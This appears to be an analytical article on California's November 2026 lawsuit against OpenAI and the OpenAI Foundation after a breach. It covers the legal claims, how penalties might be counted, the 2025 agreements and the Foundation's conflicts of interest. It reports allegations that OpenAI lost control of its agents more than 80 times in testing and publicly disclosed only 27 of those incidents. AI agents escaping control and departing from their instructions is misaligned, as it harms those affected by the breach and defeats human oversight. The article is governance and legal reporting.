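On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation as the first defendant, followed by OpenAI Group PBC. Florida's attorney general had already named the Foundation as a defendant in a consumer protection suit in June.

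Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring and misled the public about how carefully it tested them. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and resulted from a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and heavily edited documents.

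The state alleges unlawful and deceptive business practices under the Unfair Competition Law. It also asks the court to make OpenAI remove the danger under public nuisance law, which covers harm to rights that a whole community shares. The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, repayment of any money OpenAI obtained improperly, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

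The penalties depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted every person OpenAI misled, as California courts have sometimes done, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion for a million people. Court orders could matter more than the money, because a judge could require OpenAI to monitor its tests in a particular way.

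Neither the list of claims on the complaint's cover nor its introduction mentions the 2025 agreements. Bonta had strong practical reasons to leave them out. To prove a breach of the mission-only clause, the state would have to show what directors had considered, whereas a nuisance claim depends on the danger itself. The memorandum sets no penalty of its own, but the Unfair Competition Law does. A claim under the memorandum would also lead to a dispute over what state officials had said during the 2025 review, as happened with the sale of Mission Hospital in North Carolina. The state can still use the agreements later, and OpenAI's promises about the committee could be evidence of what it told the public.

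The suit suggests that the agreements are a poor source of information. If the regular meetings they require had given the state what it needed, it would not have had to issue subpoenas, and it would hardly have complained that it still lacked a full list of incidents.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that since the breach OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He also promised that the company would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards. His remarks, reported in Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, do not concern the Foundation.

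Employees may be less united behind management than they were in 2023. Bonta quotes current and former employees warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If many staff agree, the committee could order a long delay with much less fear of a walkout, the threat that defeated the old board.

Bonta is asking a judge for orders that the Foundation could have given without a lawsuit. By suing the Foundation along with the company, he is treating it as partly responsible for what the company does, which follows from its claim to control the company. His position is awkward because he is also the official who protects the Foundation's charitable assets, and any penalty it paid would come out of them.

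The Foundation may need a different defense from the company's. It could argue that managers never told the committee about the warning signs in May and June, but this would help the state's case against the company. Lawyers representing both the Foundation and the company could not easily make that argument, and nine of the eleven Foundation directors who would decide whether to make it also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain asked in September whether the Foundation's board had its own lawyers, and OpenAI has not said publicly that it does.
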